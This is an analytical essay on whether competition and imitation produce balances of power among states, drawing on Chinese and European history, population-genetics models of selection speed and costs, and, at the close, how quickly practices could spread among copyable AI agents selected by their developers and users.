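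Much of this comes from histories written well after the events, the most important of them more than a century after Qin's victory. Stories about bribes and broken promises tend to be embellished as they are retold, so the pattern of wars and conquests is more reliable than the anecdotes.

### Why the others did not catch up

The other six states could presumably copy Qin as Qin had copied Wei, and all of them had already adopted parts of the same programme. Zhao, for example, created an independent cavalry in 307 and used it to conquer the smaller state of Zhongshan and expand on its northern frontier. In 279 it made peace with Qin so that Qin could attack Chu without worrying about an attack from behind. Zhao fought Qin only when Qin attacked it in 262, and suffered a crushing defeat two years later.

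By 284 BCE, when Qin clearly threatened every other state, only Zhao could still compete with it. Reform takes money, time and a government secure enough to offend powerful subjects, and a state that has just lost half its army has none of these. Hui points out that states have the strongest motive to innovate when they are least able to. Qin made recovery harder by taking land and killing large numbers of defeated soldiers. Han and Wei eventually ceded territory without a fight.

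The reforms that the losers did manage made the Chinese states more alike, as Waltz predicts, and therefore easier to merge. A feudal kingdom depends on personal loyalties that a conqueror has to win or destroy one noble at a time. A kingdom with salaried officials and tax registers is easier to take over whole, because its administration will keep working under a new ruler. All six losers had built such administrations, though none as thoroughly as Qin.

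By 257 Qin held about half the territory in the system. It had advanced piece by piece, using each gain as a base for the next. In 236 it switched to rapid conquest, before its victims could combine again. Han fell in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221.

Competition in China was thus severe enough for selection to operate, and it favoured conscription, direct taxation and appointment on merit. There is no sign in the record that it favoured joining coalitions. Qi, which withdrew into isolation after its defeat in 284, was the last of the six to fall. But Qi was also the furthest from Qin, and Han, on Qin's border, was the first to fall, so the order may reflect distance from Qin more than foreign policy.

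### Why Europe did not go the same way

Hui argues that Europe kept its balance mainly because, for most of the period, the states that wanted to dominate it were bad at conquest, rather than because its states were better at balancing.

France and the Habsburgs, the leading contenders at the start, hired mercenaries through military contractors, borrowed from financiers, and sold public offices instead of building up their own administrations to pay for their wars. Hui calls these "self-weakening expedients". They produced a large army quickly, but lenders demanded control of future taxes, and men who had bought their posts kept much of what they collected. Unpaid troops mutinied. Both powers were often close to bankruptcy, so they could beat weaker neighbours but could not hold what they took, and wars tended to end with little change in territory.

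France had nearly come to rely on its own troops and taxes instead. In 1445, while recovering his kingdom from the English, Charles VII set up a standing cavalry of French knights and raised taxes sharply. But he kept foreign mercenaries in the infantry and continued to sell offices, and his successors relied on these easier methods when they invaded Italy in 1494. To reverse course later, France would have had to repay the loans and buy back the offices.

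According to Hui, international competition then spread the French expedients to other states, including the Habsburgs. This was a kind of socialization, but it spread a harmful practice among the strongest powers. The practice helped preserve the balance by keeping any of them from conquering the rest. If she is right, Europe had the outcome Waltz predicts partly because one of his mechanisms was working badly.

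States that reformed more seriously soon behaved more like Qin. Brandenburg, which larger armies had overrun in the Thirty Years War, built up its administration and, as Prussia, took Silesia from Austria in the 1740s. Russia reformed and defeated Sweden. Later these two and Austria divided Poland. The French Revolution abolished the sale of offices and introduced conscription, direct rule and promotion on merit, and by 1810 Napoleon was close to dominating the continent.

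Hui gives several reasons why Napoleon failed where Qin had succeeded. The French reforms were new and came all at once, so they alarmed everyone, while Qin's had seemed for decades like more of what other states were doing. Napoleon also needed allies, who supplied half of the roughly 600,000 men he took to Russia in 1812. Qin raised as many from its own subjects alone for its war against Chu in the 220s BC, although France had more people (some 25 million) than all the Warring States together (about 20 million). Because Napoleon might later need a defeated enemy as an ally, he could not treat beaten armies as Qin had done, and Prussia and Austria rebuilt theirs and turned on him. Britain's efficient system of public borrowing allowed it to pay them to do so.

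A comparison of two systems that differ in almost everything cannot establish which difference mattered. Hui does reject some rival explanations. She notes that mountains and great rivers separated the Chinese states too, and finds it hard to believe that bronze and iron weapons favoured conquest while artillery favoured defence. She says less about the sea, although the English Channel protected Britain, the most persistent of Napoleon's enemies, and no Chinese state had a comparable barrier. She sensibly does not claim that anyone could have predicted either result, but this leaves her theory, like Waltz's, difficult to refute. Her comparison does establish that a balance of power can end even when states compete intensely and copy one another widely.

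### Hiding and joining in Europe

The historian Paul Schroeder went further and denied that Europe itself fits the theory. In *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994), he surveyed about 300 years of European politics and concluded that threatened states often did something other than balance. Some hid, perhaps by declaring neutrality or keeping quiet and hoping the danger would pass, and others bandwagoned. Still others tried to "transcend" the problem by appealing to law or building institutions that would protect everyone.

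Small German states did the last of these in 1785, when Austria and Prussia were quarrelling over the future of Bavaria. They could not stop either power by force, so they invoked the law of the Holy Roman Empire and tried to form a union of their own. During the French wars after 1793, many states hid from France or joined it. After Peter the Great defeated the Swedish army in 1709, smaller powers sided with Russia. Schroeder thinks they mainly wanted a share of the Swedish empire. Prussia gained Stettin, and Hanover gained Bremen and Verden. Both benefited from helping the winner, as Bavaria did a century later.

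In *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder 1995), Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman reply that Schroeder confuses Waltz's book with neorealism in general, and that most of his cases show states responding sensibly to their circumstances. A small state that hides from a war it cannot win, for example, is protecting itself. Robert Gilpin, also a realist, expects hegemony to be common and resistance to it rare, so much of Schroeder's history fits his theory. Waltz doesn't expect states to balance every time either. His account of buck-passing and chain-ganging predicts that they will often balance badly when there are several great powers.

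These are reasonable points about neorealism, but they defend Waltz by weakening what his theory predicts. If hiding, joining and resisting all count as self-help, then self-help does not produce balances in particular. And if the theory allows for both balancing and failures to balance, only their relative frequency can count against it. The Elmans call Schroeder's evidence that states in the aggregate do not balance an important finding, and concede that it is inconsistent with a prediction of Waltz's. They would keep the theory until someone produces a better one, and meanwhile work out where it applies. In a short response, Schroeder declined to contest their complaint about how he had defined neorealism but strongly rejected the idea that his history supports the theory.

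Waltz never said that states must intend a balance, so some of Schroeder's evidence is weaker against his theory than it seems. Schroeder argues, for instance, that England entered the War of the Spanish Succession for commercial and colonial gains and not to balance against France. But English troops at Blenheim in 1704 helped balance against Louis XIV whatever the ministers in London wanted from the war. Evidence about states' behavior is more damaging than evidence about their motives, because a state that hides adds nothing to the balance, intentionally or not.

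In the same exchange, the Elmans say they think it overstates the role of selection to treat it as the basis of Waltz's theory. Waltz does write that states which ignore their situation will suffer, but in their reading his main predictions depend on statesmen who are "sensitive to costs" and respond efficiently to changing conditions. On that reading, Schroeder's cases mostly test how governments calculate. The German princes of 1785, for example, had not copied their response from a successful state, and no neighbour had just perished because it failed to respond that way.

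### Land powers and sea powers

One objection to Schroeder's method is that another historian could pick other cases. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson tried to settle the matter by counting alliances in Europe from 1495 onwards. They found that great powers tended to ally against the leading land power, but chiefly when it held roughly a third or more of the great powers' combined military capabilities. They found no such tendency against weaker leaders.

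In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), Levy and Thompson tested whether great powers also form coalitions against the leading sea power. They found that as naval strength became more concentrated in one state, coalitions against it became fewer and smaller, and other great powers allied with it more often than against it. Their explanation is that a state with a dominant army can invade its neighbours, while a state with a dominant navy mostly wants access to markets. This would help to explain why no grand coalition formed against Britain at its nineteenth-century height, or against the United States after 1991, without assuming that a coalition was only delayed.

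Schroeder's findings and theirs conflict less than one might expect. His cover states of every size, including the small ones with the best reasons to hide, while theirs cover great powers, whose help can change the result. A war in which three great powers resist a conqueror while 20 small states hide would support both sets of findings.

But a count of alliances shows only that great powers allied, and perhaps when, not whether governments foresaw danger or followed habits that had succeeded in earlier wars. The threshold fits foresight rather well, since the danger of being conquered grows with the leader's strength. A selectionist could answer that states had inherited a rule to act only against very strong leaders. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know whether states that joined coalitions later grew more, or were imitated more, than states that stayed out, and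 the number of alliances does not show that.

The European evidence is also subject to survivorship bias. Scholars study European balancing at such length partly because the system lasted until international relations became an academic field. A similar count for China that stopped in 284 BC would have included the great alliance against Qi but missed Qin's conquest of the other states, completed in 221 BC.

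### Systems on a computer

Each historical state system occurred only once, but researchers can simulate a system hundreds of times from the same starting point, varying only the random events, to see how often several states survive and how often one conquers the rest.

Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka built an early simulation of a state system in *Machiavelli in Machina* (1977). They placed states on a map of hexagonal territories and let them judge one another's strength, look for allies, fight and annex land. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll developed this approach in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990). They varied the rules by which states decide whom to attack and whom to join, which let them test directly whether states that follow realist advice preserve a world of many states or destroy it.

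In *Emergent Polarity* (1994) and *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997), Lars-Erik Cederman let the number of great powers emerge from the model. Some of his states are predators, which attack neighbours when they think they are strong enough to win, while others only defend themselves. He found that strong defences and defensive alliances, which most realists consider stabilising, could make domination by a single state more likely. When attacking is easy, several predators grow large at the same time and then block one another, but when it is hard, most never start growing, so the first to become large has no rival of similar size.

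In that model, strong states check each other because each has grown by absorbing its neighbours, so a world of many small, well-defended states may be more fragile than one of a few large, aggressive states. This is hard to square with the view that selection for good defences keeps a system balanced.

A small calculation shows how sensitive such models are to their assumptions. Suppose two states start with five provinces each, and the loser of each war gives one province to the winner. When they have the same number of provinces, each is equally likely to win. Once one is ahead, its chance of winning the next war may be above or below 50%. The table gives the average number of wars before one state holds all ten provinces.

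| Larger state's chance of winning each war | Average number of wars until one state has everything |
|---|---|
| 60% | 15 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 40% | 54 |
| 20% | 901 |

In every row, one state eventually takes everything, because a state that has lost its last province never comes back. The time this takes varies. A researcher who stops each run after 100 wars will find that nearly all the runs in the top row have ended in hegemony, but only about one in ten in the bottom row. A report that "most runs stayed balanced" therefore means little without the length of the runs, and the same is true of a report that Europe stayed balanced for three centuries.

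The rows can also stand for different mechanisms. In the top row, the larger state has an advantage, perhaps because it fights with better methods. If the smaller state emulates them, the odds become even, and the two states last for 25 wars on average instead of 15. Emulation does not help if the advantage comes simply from having more provinces. The lower rows require something that favours the smaller state because it is smaller, such as external balancing, in which outsiders come to its aid. If this help cuts the larger state's chances to 20 percent, the contest lasts about 900 wars.

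The calculation assumes that outsiders help, and explaining why they would is most of the difficulty. A proper test of Waltz's mechanisms would need a model in which states differ in whether they help, pass that habit on to the provinces they gain, and copy successful neighbours. It would have to record which states help as well as how many survive. Competition would be selecting for balancing if helpers became a larger share of the survivors, and socialization would be spreading it if non-helpers started to help after seeing helpers prosper.

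Adding imitation might shorten the life of such a system. In the six-state example, the coalition dissolved when states copied the best performers. A simulated state that learned only by observing its neighbours would likewise learn to stay out of the coalition, and the rising power would move towards the top row of the table.

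## How many generations and losses selection needs

Suppose that states which balance do better than states which don't, despite the free-riding that broke up the coalition in the six-state example. Waltz's two mechanisms would then push states toward balancing, but this would take time, and competition would also require some states to lose. Waltz did not work out how long it would take or how many states would have to lose. Biologists have long made such calculations for genes, and the simplest ones apply to any practice that passes intact from one unit to another.

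### From 5 percent to 95 percent

Let *p* be the share of states that have the practice, and let *s* be its advantage. If *s* is 0.1, states with the practice leave 11 successors in the next generation for every 10 left by the same number of states without it. A generation is one round of events that test practices and change how common they are. A successor may be the same state, if it survived, or a new state that replaced a dead one and copied a survivor's practices.

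In each generation, *p* rises by about *s*·*p*(1 − *p*). With an advantage of *s* = 0.1, a practice held by 5 percent of states gains about half a percentage point in a generation, and one held by 50 percent gains 2.5 points. Growth is slow at first because few states have the practice to pass on, and slows again near the end because few states without it remain.

The easiest way to find the total time is to follow the odds, the number of states with the practice divided by the number without it. The odds grow by a factor of about 1 + *s* in every generation. To go from 5 percent to 95 percent they must rise from 1:19 to 19:1, which is a factor of 361. The natural logarithm of 361 is about 5.9, so the spread takes roughly 5.9/*s* generations, or 59 if *s* is 0.1. (Compounding at exactly 10 percent gives 62, a difference too small to matter here.)

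States have no natural generation, so the number of years selection needs depends on what one counts as a generation. Rulers are replaced about every ten years, and a cohort of officers and officials perhaps every 25. Waltz lists five would-be hegemons, from Charles V to Hitler, in the 426 years between Charles's election as emperor in 1519 and Hitler's defeat in 1945, or about one every 85 years. The longest candidate for a generation is the time it takes for as many great powers to lose their rank as the system usually contains. By the usual count, about eight did so between 1495 and 1945: the Ottoman Empire, the Dutch Republic, Sweden, Spain, Austria-Hungary, Italy, Germany and Japan.

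| What counts as one round | Approximate length | Time for 59 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler or government | 10 years | 590 years |
| A cohort of officers and officials | 25 years | 1,500 years |
| The gap between bids for European hegemony | 85 years | 5,000 years |
| A full turnover of the great powers | 450 years | 27,000 years |

A shorter round, as in the top row, makes selection faster only if the practice gives as large an advantage in each short round as in a long one. If balancing gives a state a 10 percent advantage each time someone tries to dominate Europe, that is only a little over 1 percent per decade, and the practice takes 5,000 years to spread whichever round is used. The right round is the interval between events that test the practice. For balancing against a hegemon that is the third row, though a tax system or a conscription law gets tested more often.

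Five bids for hegemony would have raised a practice with a 10 percent advantage from 5 percent of states to about 8 percent. For it to reach 95 percent in those five rounds, its odds would have had to more than triple each time. An advantage that large is conceivable in a war of conquest, but anyone who credits selection with Europe's balances has to assume either an advantage of roughly that size or that balancing was already common in 1519 for some other reason.

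### Why a weak advantage costs as many states as a strong one

The number of losses selection needs is a separate question from the number of years. Suppose five of 100 states have the practice. One of the other 95 dies because it lacked the practice (a selective loss), and the new state that replaces it copies a survivor at random. The chance that it copies a state with the practice is about one in 20, so it takes about 20 such deaths for the practice to gain a sixth holder. Once half the states have it, each further gain takes about two deaths. Going from five holders to 95 takes about 294 deaths in total, or 2.9 times the number of states in the system.

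In general, the number of selective losses is ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.9, times the standing population. This total does not depend on the advantage *s*, because a weaker advantage causes fewer selective losses per generation but takes proportionally more generations to spread. For eight great powers, the total is about 24 removals, each followed by a replacement.

The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane (1957), in *The cost of natural selection*, was the first to calculate this cost. He was mainly concerned with species that reproduce sexually, for which the calculation is more complicated. The version without sexual inheritance suits states better, since a new state doesn't inherit half its institutions from each of two parents. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2021), in *Haldane’s cost of selection imposes a mild constraint on adaptation*, give Haldane's result for that version as −ln(*p*₀)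 times the population, where *p*₀ is the practice's starting share. This assumes the practice spreads to everyone. Starting from 5 percent, the cost is 3.0 times the population instead of 2.9.

The figure of 24 assumes that one newcomer replaces each lost state and copies a survivor at random. It also assumes that states keep their practices until they die and that the practice keeps a modest advantage throughout. If the advantage were so large that every state without the practice died at once, losses would equal only 95 percent of the population, but the remaining 5 percent would have to supply successors for the whole system. The formula also treats states as divisible, although 5 percent of eight is less than half a state. If the practice starts with one great power in eight and spreads to all of them, the formula gives about 17 losses. If every newcomer happened to copy the one state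 that had the practice, seven would be enough.

A system cannot survive even seven losses if no new states replace the losers, as Qin's conquest of its rivals showed. In Europe, new powers did replace many of the losers. Prussia and Russia rose as Sweden and the Dutch Republic declined, and the United States and Japan came in from outside. At the rate of eight lost ranks in 450 years, 24 losses would take a little over 1,300 years. That estimate generously assumes that all eight powers lost their rank because they failed to balance, which was not true of at least the Dutch. Selection would be about as slow in the wider system of states. With 100 states, it would require 294 selective losses. At about one state death every four years, the rate implied by the counts of Fazal's data, these would take nearly 1,200 years even if no state died because of its location.

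Only a small part of all turnover is likely to be selective. In the example with *s* at 0.1, if all eight places change hands in each of the 59 generations, there are about 470 replacements, and only 24 of them happen because of the practice. A historian who examined one of the 470 at random would have about a one-in-20 chance of finding that it was related to balancing.

### Several practices at once

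Haldane argued more broadly that selection cannot act strongly on many traits at once. He used the peppered moth as an example. After smoke blackened the trees in industrial England, birds could spot the pale moths so easily that their frequency might halve in a day. Haldane calculated that if ten other independently inherited traits had faced equally strong selection, only one in 1,024 of the original type would have survived, and the species would presumably have died out. The same ten episodes would not have wiped out the species if they had occurred in different centuries.

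There are too few great powers for even a small part of that. Suppose that surviving a given period required three unrelated practices, such as an honest tax service, a trained general staff and a habit of joining coalitions. If half the great powers had each practice, only about one in eight would have all three. Competition that selects strongly for effective armies can therefore select only weakly for joining alliances.

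Biologists have since found ways around Haldane's limit, and some of them help Waltz's argument. Haldane thought a species could probably bear selective deaths of no more than about 10 percent, and so could complete only one substitution every 300 generations. Warren Ewens objected in 1970 that this compares a population with an ideal individual carrying every favourable gene, and no such individual exists when many genes are spreading at once. The relevant comparison is with the best competitor actually present, which is also how Alchian thought about firms. On that basis, with a population of a million and an advantage of 1 percent, the limit falls to about 20 generations per substitution. But Matheson and colleagues point out that this argument does not change the number of selective deaths.

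John Maynard Smith argued that one death can count towards several genetic substitutions at once. The partition of Poland is an example among states, since it eliminated a country with a small army, a poor treasury and no dependable ally. Selection therefore needs fewer losses. It also spreads whatever else the survivors happen to share, because an eliminated state's harmless practices disappear along with its harmful ones.

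*Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection*, on the website Frozen Evolution, objects instead that the dilemma arises only under hard selection, where individuals die if they fall below a fixed standard. Under soft selection, they compete for a limited number of places, so some would lose anyway and selection affects only which ones. Great-power rank looks like a case of soft selection, because a state holds it by comparison with others. On this view, the 24 losses need not be additional to the ordinary turnover of great powers, but they still have to happen and to fall on the right states.

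Soft selection also requires more candidates than places. For organisms without sexual inheritance, Matheson and colleagues report a formula from the 1970s for the fastest rate a population can sustain: one substitution every −ln(*p*₀)/ln(*k*) generations, where *p*₀ is the starting frequency and *k* is the number of offspring for each place. If 11 candidates appear for every ten places, a practice that starts at 5 percent needs at least 31 generations. If *k* is exactly 1, the logarithm is zero and no number of generations is enough, because any selective loss leaves a place empty. The formula quantifies Penrose's objection about surplus births, since *k* is probably close to 1 for great powers.

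It would help to know what proportion of losses are selective. Matheson and colleagues estimated this for thale cress, a small weed that geneticists often use. Their experiment grew 517 genetic types under eight combinations of climate, watering and crowding. They found that a much higher proportion of deaths was selective than earlier writers had expected, and that the resulting limits on the speed of selection were mild. They could make this estimate because they could plant the same type many times in the same conditions. The same method can't be used on states, because nobody can rerun history to see how Sweden in 1700 would have fared beside Russia with a different foreign policy.

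The biologist P. J. Darlington also thought Haldane had set the cost too high, but he still concluded that most species, most of the time, are not fully adapted and are only a little better than their competitors for the time being. If that holds for organisms that have had millions of generations, it is fair to expect the same of states.

### When losers shrink

To account for great powers that lose strength but survive, let *p* be the share of the system's total strength held by states with the practice, rather than the share of states that have it. A defeat in which a state loses a tenth of an average great power's strength then counts as a tenth of a removal.

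The number of defeats needed depends on who gets the tenth. If it goes to the other states roughly in proportion to their size, the earlier calculation still applies, and eight great powers need about 240 such defeats instead of 24 removals. If states with the practice take all of it, every transfer raises *p* by its full amount. Those states then need to gain only 90 percent of the system's strength, which is equal to 7.2 great powers and takes 72 defeats.

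Conquest by the states that have the practice is therefore about three times as efficient as death and random replacement, because the winners keep what they take. But if a single small state held the original 5 percent, it ends up with 95 percent of the strength in the system. The practice has spread almost everywhere, and if the practice was balancing, that state has no one left to balance against. To avoid this, large winners would have to break up from time to time into states that kept the practice.

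States can also lose by failing to spread their traits. Matheson and colleagues note that selection through reduced fertility is mathematically the same as selection through death, so a selective death in Haldane's sense includes offspring that never existed. Rendall observes that states reproduce their traits either by "having babies", as when they found colonies, or by "having students", the states that copy them. A state whose army no other country imitates has lost potential students even if it never loses a battle. Some of the 2.9 populations' worth of losses may be of this kind, in which case far fewer states would have had to die.

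### Clans in New Guinea

Small societies have sometimes died out much faster than states do, so they give a better idea of what elimination can achieve. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, collected reports of warfare and group extinction in New Guinea from before colonial governments suppressed the fighting, to find out whether a custom that helps a group could spread because groups with it outlasted groups without it. Between 1.6 and 31.3 percent of groups went extinct in a 25-year generation, depending on the region. Extinction usually meant that a defeated group broke up and its survivors went to live with other groups.

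Soltis and colleagues estimated that a trait would take some 500 to 1,000 years to spread by this kind of group selection. The time given by the loss formula depends heavily on which region's extinction rate is used. If every extinction were selective, a custom would spread from 5 percent of groups to 95 percent in about nine generations, or roughly 235 years, at the highest rate, and in about 184 generations, or 4,600 years, at the lowest. At a rate of 10 percent, well inside the range, it would take some 740 years. If only half of the extinctions were selective, each of these times would double.

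A process that takes five hundred years can matter in the history of a region, but it is far too slow to explain anything that changed within a century, such as the growth of trade or a new form of government. Only about 6 percent of great powers lose their rank every 25 years, which is towards the low end of the New Guinea range. The New Guinea groups also had replacements nearby, because a neighbouring group could grow, divide and settle the empty land.

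Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that groups compete but doubts that they hold their customs as passively as they do in these models. The models usually need something to keep groups different while people move between them, such as a tendency to conform or to punish norm-breakers. Smith reads the evidence as showing that people evaluate and redesign their norms where they can, mostly out of self-interest, and that they often improve the group's chances because their own fortunes depend on the group's. A custom adopted on purpose could spread in much less than 500 years, and its spread would be poor evidence of selection.

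### What luck does to eight states

These calculations all describe averages over large numbers. In the 1960s, to explain evidence that proteins had changed far faster than Haldane's limit seemed to allow, Motoo Kimura proposed that most of the changes were neutral, meaning that they had spread by chance without benefiting the organisms that carried them. There are so few great powers that their practices could also spread by chance, without benefiting the states that adopt them.

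The Moran model shows how much the outcome of selection depends on the number of units. At each step, one unit picked at random disappears. Its replacement inherits the practice, or the lack of it, from another unit picked with a probability proportional to its fitness. The process ends when every unit has the practice or none does. If *i* of *N* units have it at the start, and their fitness is *r* times that of the others, the chance that it takes over is (1 − 1/*r*ⁱ)/(1 − 1/*r*ᴺ). A practice that has no effect on fitness (*r* = 1) takes over with a probability equal to its starting share, *i*/*N*.

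| Units with the practice at the start | Chance of taking over if useless | Chance with a 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 17% |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 59% |
| 1 of 10,000 | 0.01% | 9% |
| 1,250 of 10,000 | 12.5% | Almost 100% |

The first and last rows start from the same share, one in eight. With 10,000 units, a 10 percent advantage is enough for the practice to take over. With eight units, it raises the chance of that by less than five percentage points, and the practice dies out about five times in six. Even a large population usually loses a good practice that only one unit has tried (third row). But once a fair number of units in a large population have the practice, a run of bad luck can no longer remove them all.

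A harmful practice, one that leaves the other units 10 percent fitter than its holder, still spreads from one of eight units to all of them nearly 9 percent of the time. The helpful practice does so only about twice as often. An observer who found all eight great powers doing the same thing, and knew that one of them had started it, would therefore have only weak evidence that it had helped them. Waltz's visitor to the shoe shops could infer that the surviving shops were in good locations because the town was one of many and shops open and close all the time.

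Chance also makes units alike faster than weak selection does. When a practice that gives no advantage spreads from one unit to all eight, it takes 56 replacements on average in the model, or seven per place. By the large-population formula, a practice with a 10 percent advantage needs about 470 replacements to spread. Long before then, chance would usually have left all eight great powers with the practice or all eight without it.

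### Thirteen comparisons and no deaths

Selection can work through imitation without losers disappearing. Imitation is often modeled with the Fermi rule, in which each unit compares its payoff with that of one other unit, picked at random, and copies that unit's practice with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*βd*)). Here *d* is the other unit's payoff minus its own, and *β*, the selection strength, measures how closely units respond to the difference. When *β* is zero, a unit copies half the time regardless of payoffs, and when *β* is very large, it almost always copies a unit that is doing better.

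Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use this rule with *β* set to 1 to simulate how 512 users might copy one another's choice of AI assistant and instructions. Suppose that states follow the rule with the same selection strength, and that a state with the practice earns 1 more than a state without it. A state that is behind then copies one that is ahead 73 percent of the time, and a state that is ahead copies one that is behind 27 percent of the time. The difference, 0.46, is the net pull towards the practice. Substituting it for *s* in the earlier formula gives 5.9/0.46, so the practice spreads from 5 percent of states to 95 percent in about 13 rounds of comparison, without any state dying.

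That figure depends heavily on the payoff gap. Willis and colleagues scale payoffs from 0 to 1, so the largest possible gap is 1, the difference between the game's best and worst results.

| Payoff gap, with selection strength 1 | Chance that the worse-off copies the better-off | Rounds from 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 24 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 118 |

With a gap of 0.1, imitation under this rule takes twice as many rounds as selection by elimination with an advantage of 0.1. The two numbers measure different things, but the comparison suggests that the speed of imitation depends on how well states can detect the difference in results and act on it. Only the product of *β* and the gap matters, so states that are ten times as sensitive to a gap of 0.1 also take 13 rounds. States that always copy the better performer take six.

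Rounds of comparison can also be much shorter than generations of states. A war ministry can read its attachés' reports every year, though it may act on them only once in a decade. At one serious comparison every ten years, 13 rounds take 130 years. The Prussian general staff spread to the other main powers in about 35 years after 1871, partly because governments were all looking at Prussia rather than choosing their models at random. If every state without a practice compares itself with the same successful state that has it in each round, and states that have it stop comparing themselves with those that don't, the share without it falls from 95 percent to under 5 percent in three rounds.

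Imitation also gives a rare practice better odds in a small system. Under the Fermi rule with a gap of 1, a practice that one of eight states has tried spreads to all of them 63 percent of the time. With a gap of 0.1, it does so 17 percent of the time, about the same as in the Moran model.

Boyd and Richerson later applied this idea to group-beneficial norms. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* models a population of partly separate groups in which people imitate successful individuals. Such norms can then spread rapidly under plausible conditions, and useful norms that arose in different groups can combine. Elimination is bad at combining norms because a group's useful norms disappear when the group does. But a norm has to be able to persist inside a group before the neighbours can see it succeed, and joining a coalition could not persist among the imitators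 in the six-state example.

### What imitation still needs

A state can copy only what it can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts radio antennas on lobster boats, which rival crews can notice and copy, with an effective bookkeeping system, which they may never notice. The bookkeeping could still spread if groups without it tended to fail, because elimination, unlike imitation, does not require anyone to identify the practice. Among states, a new rifle is like the antenna, while a habit of consulting allies before a crisis is more like the bookkeeping and may spread only as fast as states die, if it spreads at all.

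The results must also be visible, and they must reflect the practice. The Fermi calculation assumes that the copied practice is what made the more successful state better off. If something else explains the difference, states copy the practice just as fast but gain nothing, as when Austria adopted the bayonet charge. If governments credit the wrong practice half the time, and a mistaken copier gains nothing but keeps its old practice, the net pull halves and 13 rounds become about 26. If the wrong practice is more conspicuous, it will spread first.

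A further difficulty arises when circumstances vary. In *Context-based Imitation and the Evolution of Behavioral Rules*, Urbano Arellano and Wang (2023) model people who compare themselves only with others in the same situation, copy anyone who is doing better, and then apply the copied rule in every situation. The rule that comes out ahead most often spreads, however small its lead. For example, a large peacetime army might leave a state slightly poorer than its neighbours in four periods out of five and save it from conquest in the fifth. Governments that imitate in this way would give up the army, although it is worth far more than it costs. Elimination would favour the army, provided that conquered states were not restored.

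A population of such imitators settles on one rule only if that rule beats each of the others in a majority of situations, weighted by how often they occur. Otherwise the population may never settle. For example, if rule A beats B in two situations out of three, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, each rule becomes common in turn and then gives way to the next. The formula excludes such cycles by assumption, because a fixed *s* means that the practice has the same advantage in every century and whatever other states do.

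The simple models also assume that a copier takes the whole practice from one source. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* reports that the philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts people learn this way. He thinks they usually combine what they pick up from several others with what they find out for themselves, so a cultural trait has no clear parent and selection has no line of descent to act on. Japan, for example, modelled its navy on Britain's and its army first on France's and then on Prussia's. Mixing may produce something better than any of the originals, but it makes it harder to tell which part worked.

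Finally, somebody has to try the practice first. When *p* is zero, *s*·*p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so neither competition nor imitation can change anything. A calculation that starts at 5 percent leaves out this wait, which may be the longest part. Suppose each of eight governments has a 1 percent chance per round of trying a new practice that would give it a 10 percent advantage. One of them will try it about every 12 rounds, but with eight states the practice catches on only 17 percent of the time, so the average wait for a successful trial is about 73 rounds. Among 10,000 units with the same habits, about 100 would try it in every round, and about nine of those trials would start a lasting spread.

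## How fast selection and imitation run among copyable AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. If a practice's advantage and the copying rule are the same, the practice needs as many rounds to spread among AI agents as among states. But a round among great powers may last decades, while software agents can finish some trials in hours. How much faster the practice spreads among agents depends on what people or agents copy and how soon a trial gives a result.

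### What gets copied, and who decides

The largest part of an agent is its model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. An agent also has written instructions, a memory of earlier work, and tools such as a code editor. A company may run many agents as an organisation, with different instructions for each role.

According to the investor Tunguz, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that anyone can download. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes. The times below are illustrative and assume a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

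| Item | Assumed size | Time to copy | Who decides today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 10 kilobytes | Far less than a second | The user or developer |
| Memory and tools | 1 gigabyte | About a second | The user or developer |
| Weights | 2.8 terabytes | 37 minutes | The developer, or anyone with the hardware if the weights are public |
| Organisation of 100 agents sharing one model | 2.9 terabytes | 39 minutes | Whoever runs it |

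Running the copy costs more than making it. An owner needs about 15 specialised chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, to load the 2.8-terabyte model. Once loaded, the model can serve many agents at once, so the hundredth agent needs much less new hardware than the first. Copying an organisation also leaves out some of what the original relied on, such as its customers, bank accounts and permission to use other companies' systems.

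Developers and users already select among agents. A developer tests several versions and releases the best, and a user switches to an assistant that a colleague recommends. This selection resembles plant breeding more than war, because people decide what counts as winning, and a losing agent disappears when they stop running it.

Selection through conflict would require agents that answer to nobody, control their own computers and money, and can take these from one another. These conditions would be much closer to Waltz's anarchy, but they are hypothetical. In all the experiments below, people or procedures designed by people do the selecting, so the results can show how fast copying runs but not what conflict would favour.

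### What exact copying changes

States copy one another badly, and bad copying can cancel a practice's advantage. Suppose states with a useful practice leave 11 successors for every 10 left by other states, but one in ten of their successors fails to adopt it. On average, only 9.9 successors have the practice, so it slowly disappears. With exact copying, all 11 have it and it spreads.

Agents with identical files may still behave differently, because language models usually generate text partly at random and the copies may face different tasks. But a successor agent can copy everything from its predecessor, so unlike the Prussian army's admirers, it doesn't have to work out which parts mattered.

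Copying also removes the shortage of newcomers that Penrose noticed among firms. With 11 candidates for every ten places, a practice that started at 5 percent needed at least 31 generations to spread. One generation is enough with 20 candidates for every place, which an operator who can start any number of copies can easily supply. The number of selective losses does not fall, but each loss now only requires closing one program and opening another.

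Trials can also run in parallel, so new practices get tried sooner. An operator can give each of 1,000 agents a different instruction in one afternoon. But parallel trials don't speed up a series of improvements that build on each other, because each step has to wait for the result of the one before it.

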